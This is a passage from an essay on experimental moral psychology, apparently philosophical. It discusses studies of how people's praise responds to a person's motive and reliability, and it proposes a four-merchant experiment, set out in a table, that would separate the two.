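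Experiments can also give us reason to distrust a judgment by showing what it responds to. Alcala and colleagues reminded some participants that Mulberry could have spent his donation on advertising, in which case none of the money would have gone to charity. His rating rose from 5.28 to 6.56. When they reminded others that the advertiser could have given to charity, the advertiser's rating fell from 6.76 to 5.58. The reminders didn't change what Mulberry did or why he did it, and they mentioned only what he could have done, not what he would have done. If he deserves a particular amount of approval in each case, at least one rating in each pair must be wrong.

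But we can't learn which one is right by counting ratings. A careful survey of Huck's neighbours would have shown only that most of them thought he deserved no praise for helping Jim. Philosophers who disagree with a majority should still explain where it goes wrong. If most people gave Otto credit in the busiest town, Singh could reply that they were confusing a good reason to shop there with a good reason to praise him, and another experiment could test whether they were.

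### Separating motive from reliability

None of these studies varies a person's motive and reliability independently. In the Spanish experiment, participants also predicted how likely each person was to do good in future, and their predictions closely followed their moral ratings. They judged someone who gave blood to win praise to be less moral and less likely to help again, so his low moral rating could reflect either his motive or his apparent unreliability.

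Hafenbrädl's last experiment used real money, but it measured trust rather than praise for good deeds. Each of 1,522 participants decided how much of 30 cents to send to a partner, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They then learned something about the partner and decided again. On average, they sent 5.6 cents less to partners who had donated to charity only after being offered a bonus and who mentioned only the donation, and 2.6 cents less to those who admitted to the bonus.

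A better experiment would describe four merchants who each charge a child the fair price today. Two do it for profit and two because it is fair, and one merchant in each pair has a much better record of charging fairly. The table shows how much credit participants should give for today's sale if they care only about reliability, care only about motive, or require both.

| Motive today | Fair prices in 100 decisions | Only reliability matters | Only motive matters | Both are required |
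|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 60 | Low | Low | Low |
| Profit | 99 | High | Low | Low |
| Fairness | 60 | Low | High | Low |
| Fairness | 99 | High | High | High |

If participants learn only that a merchant charges fair prices 60 times in 100, they may conclude that she hardly cares about fairness and give her a low score for that reason. The story should explain that she faced much greater temptations on the other 40 occasions, and that all four merchants faced the same temptation today. It should also make the profit-seekers open about their motive, so that participants don't mark them down for pretending.

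Participants should give separate ratings for how much credit the merchant deserves for today's sale, how good the merchant's character is, and how likely the merchant is to charge a fair price next week. If the merchant's record affected only the last two ratings, people would be distinguishing moral worth from virtue as Isserow does. Half of the participants should see all four merchants together, because the difference between the shelter and the coffee shop disappeared when people could compare the two.

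Participants might give all the merchants low scores for credit, because charging a fair price is a duty and, as Anderson (2024) puts it in the title, *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*. The study would therefore need enough participants to detect small differences near the bottom of the scale. It could also include a fifth merchant, who means to be fair but charges the right price only because she accidentally drops an extra coin into the child's hand.
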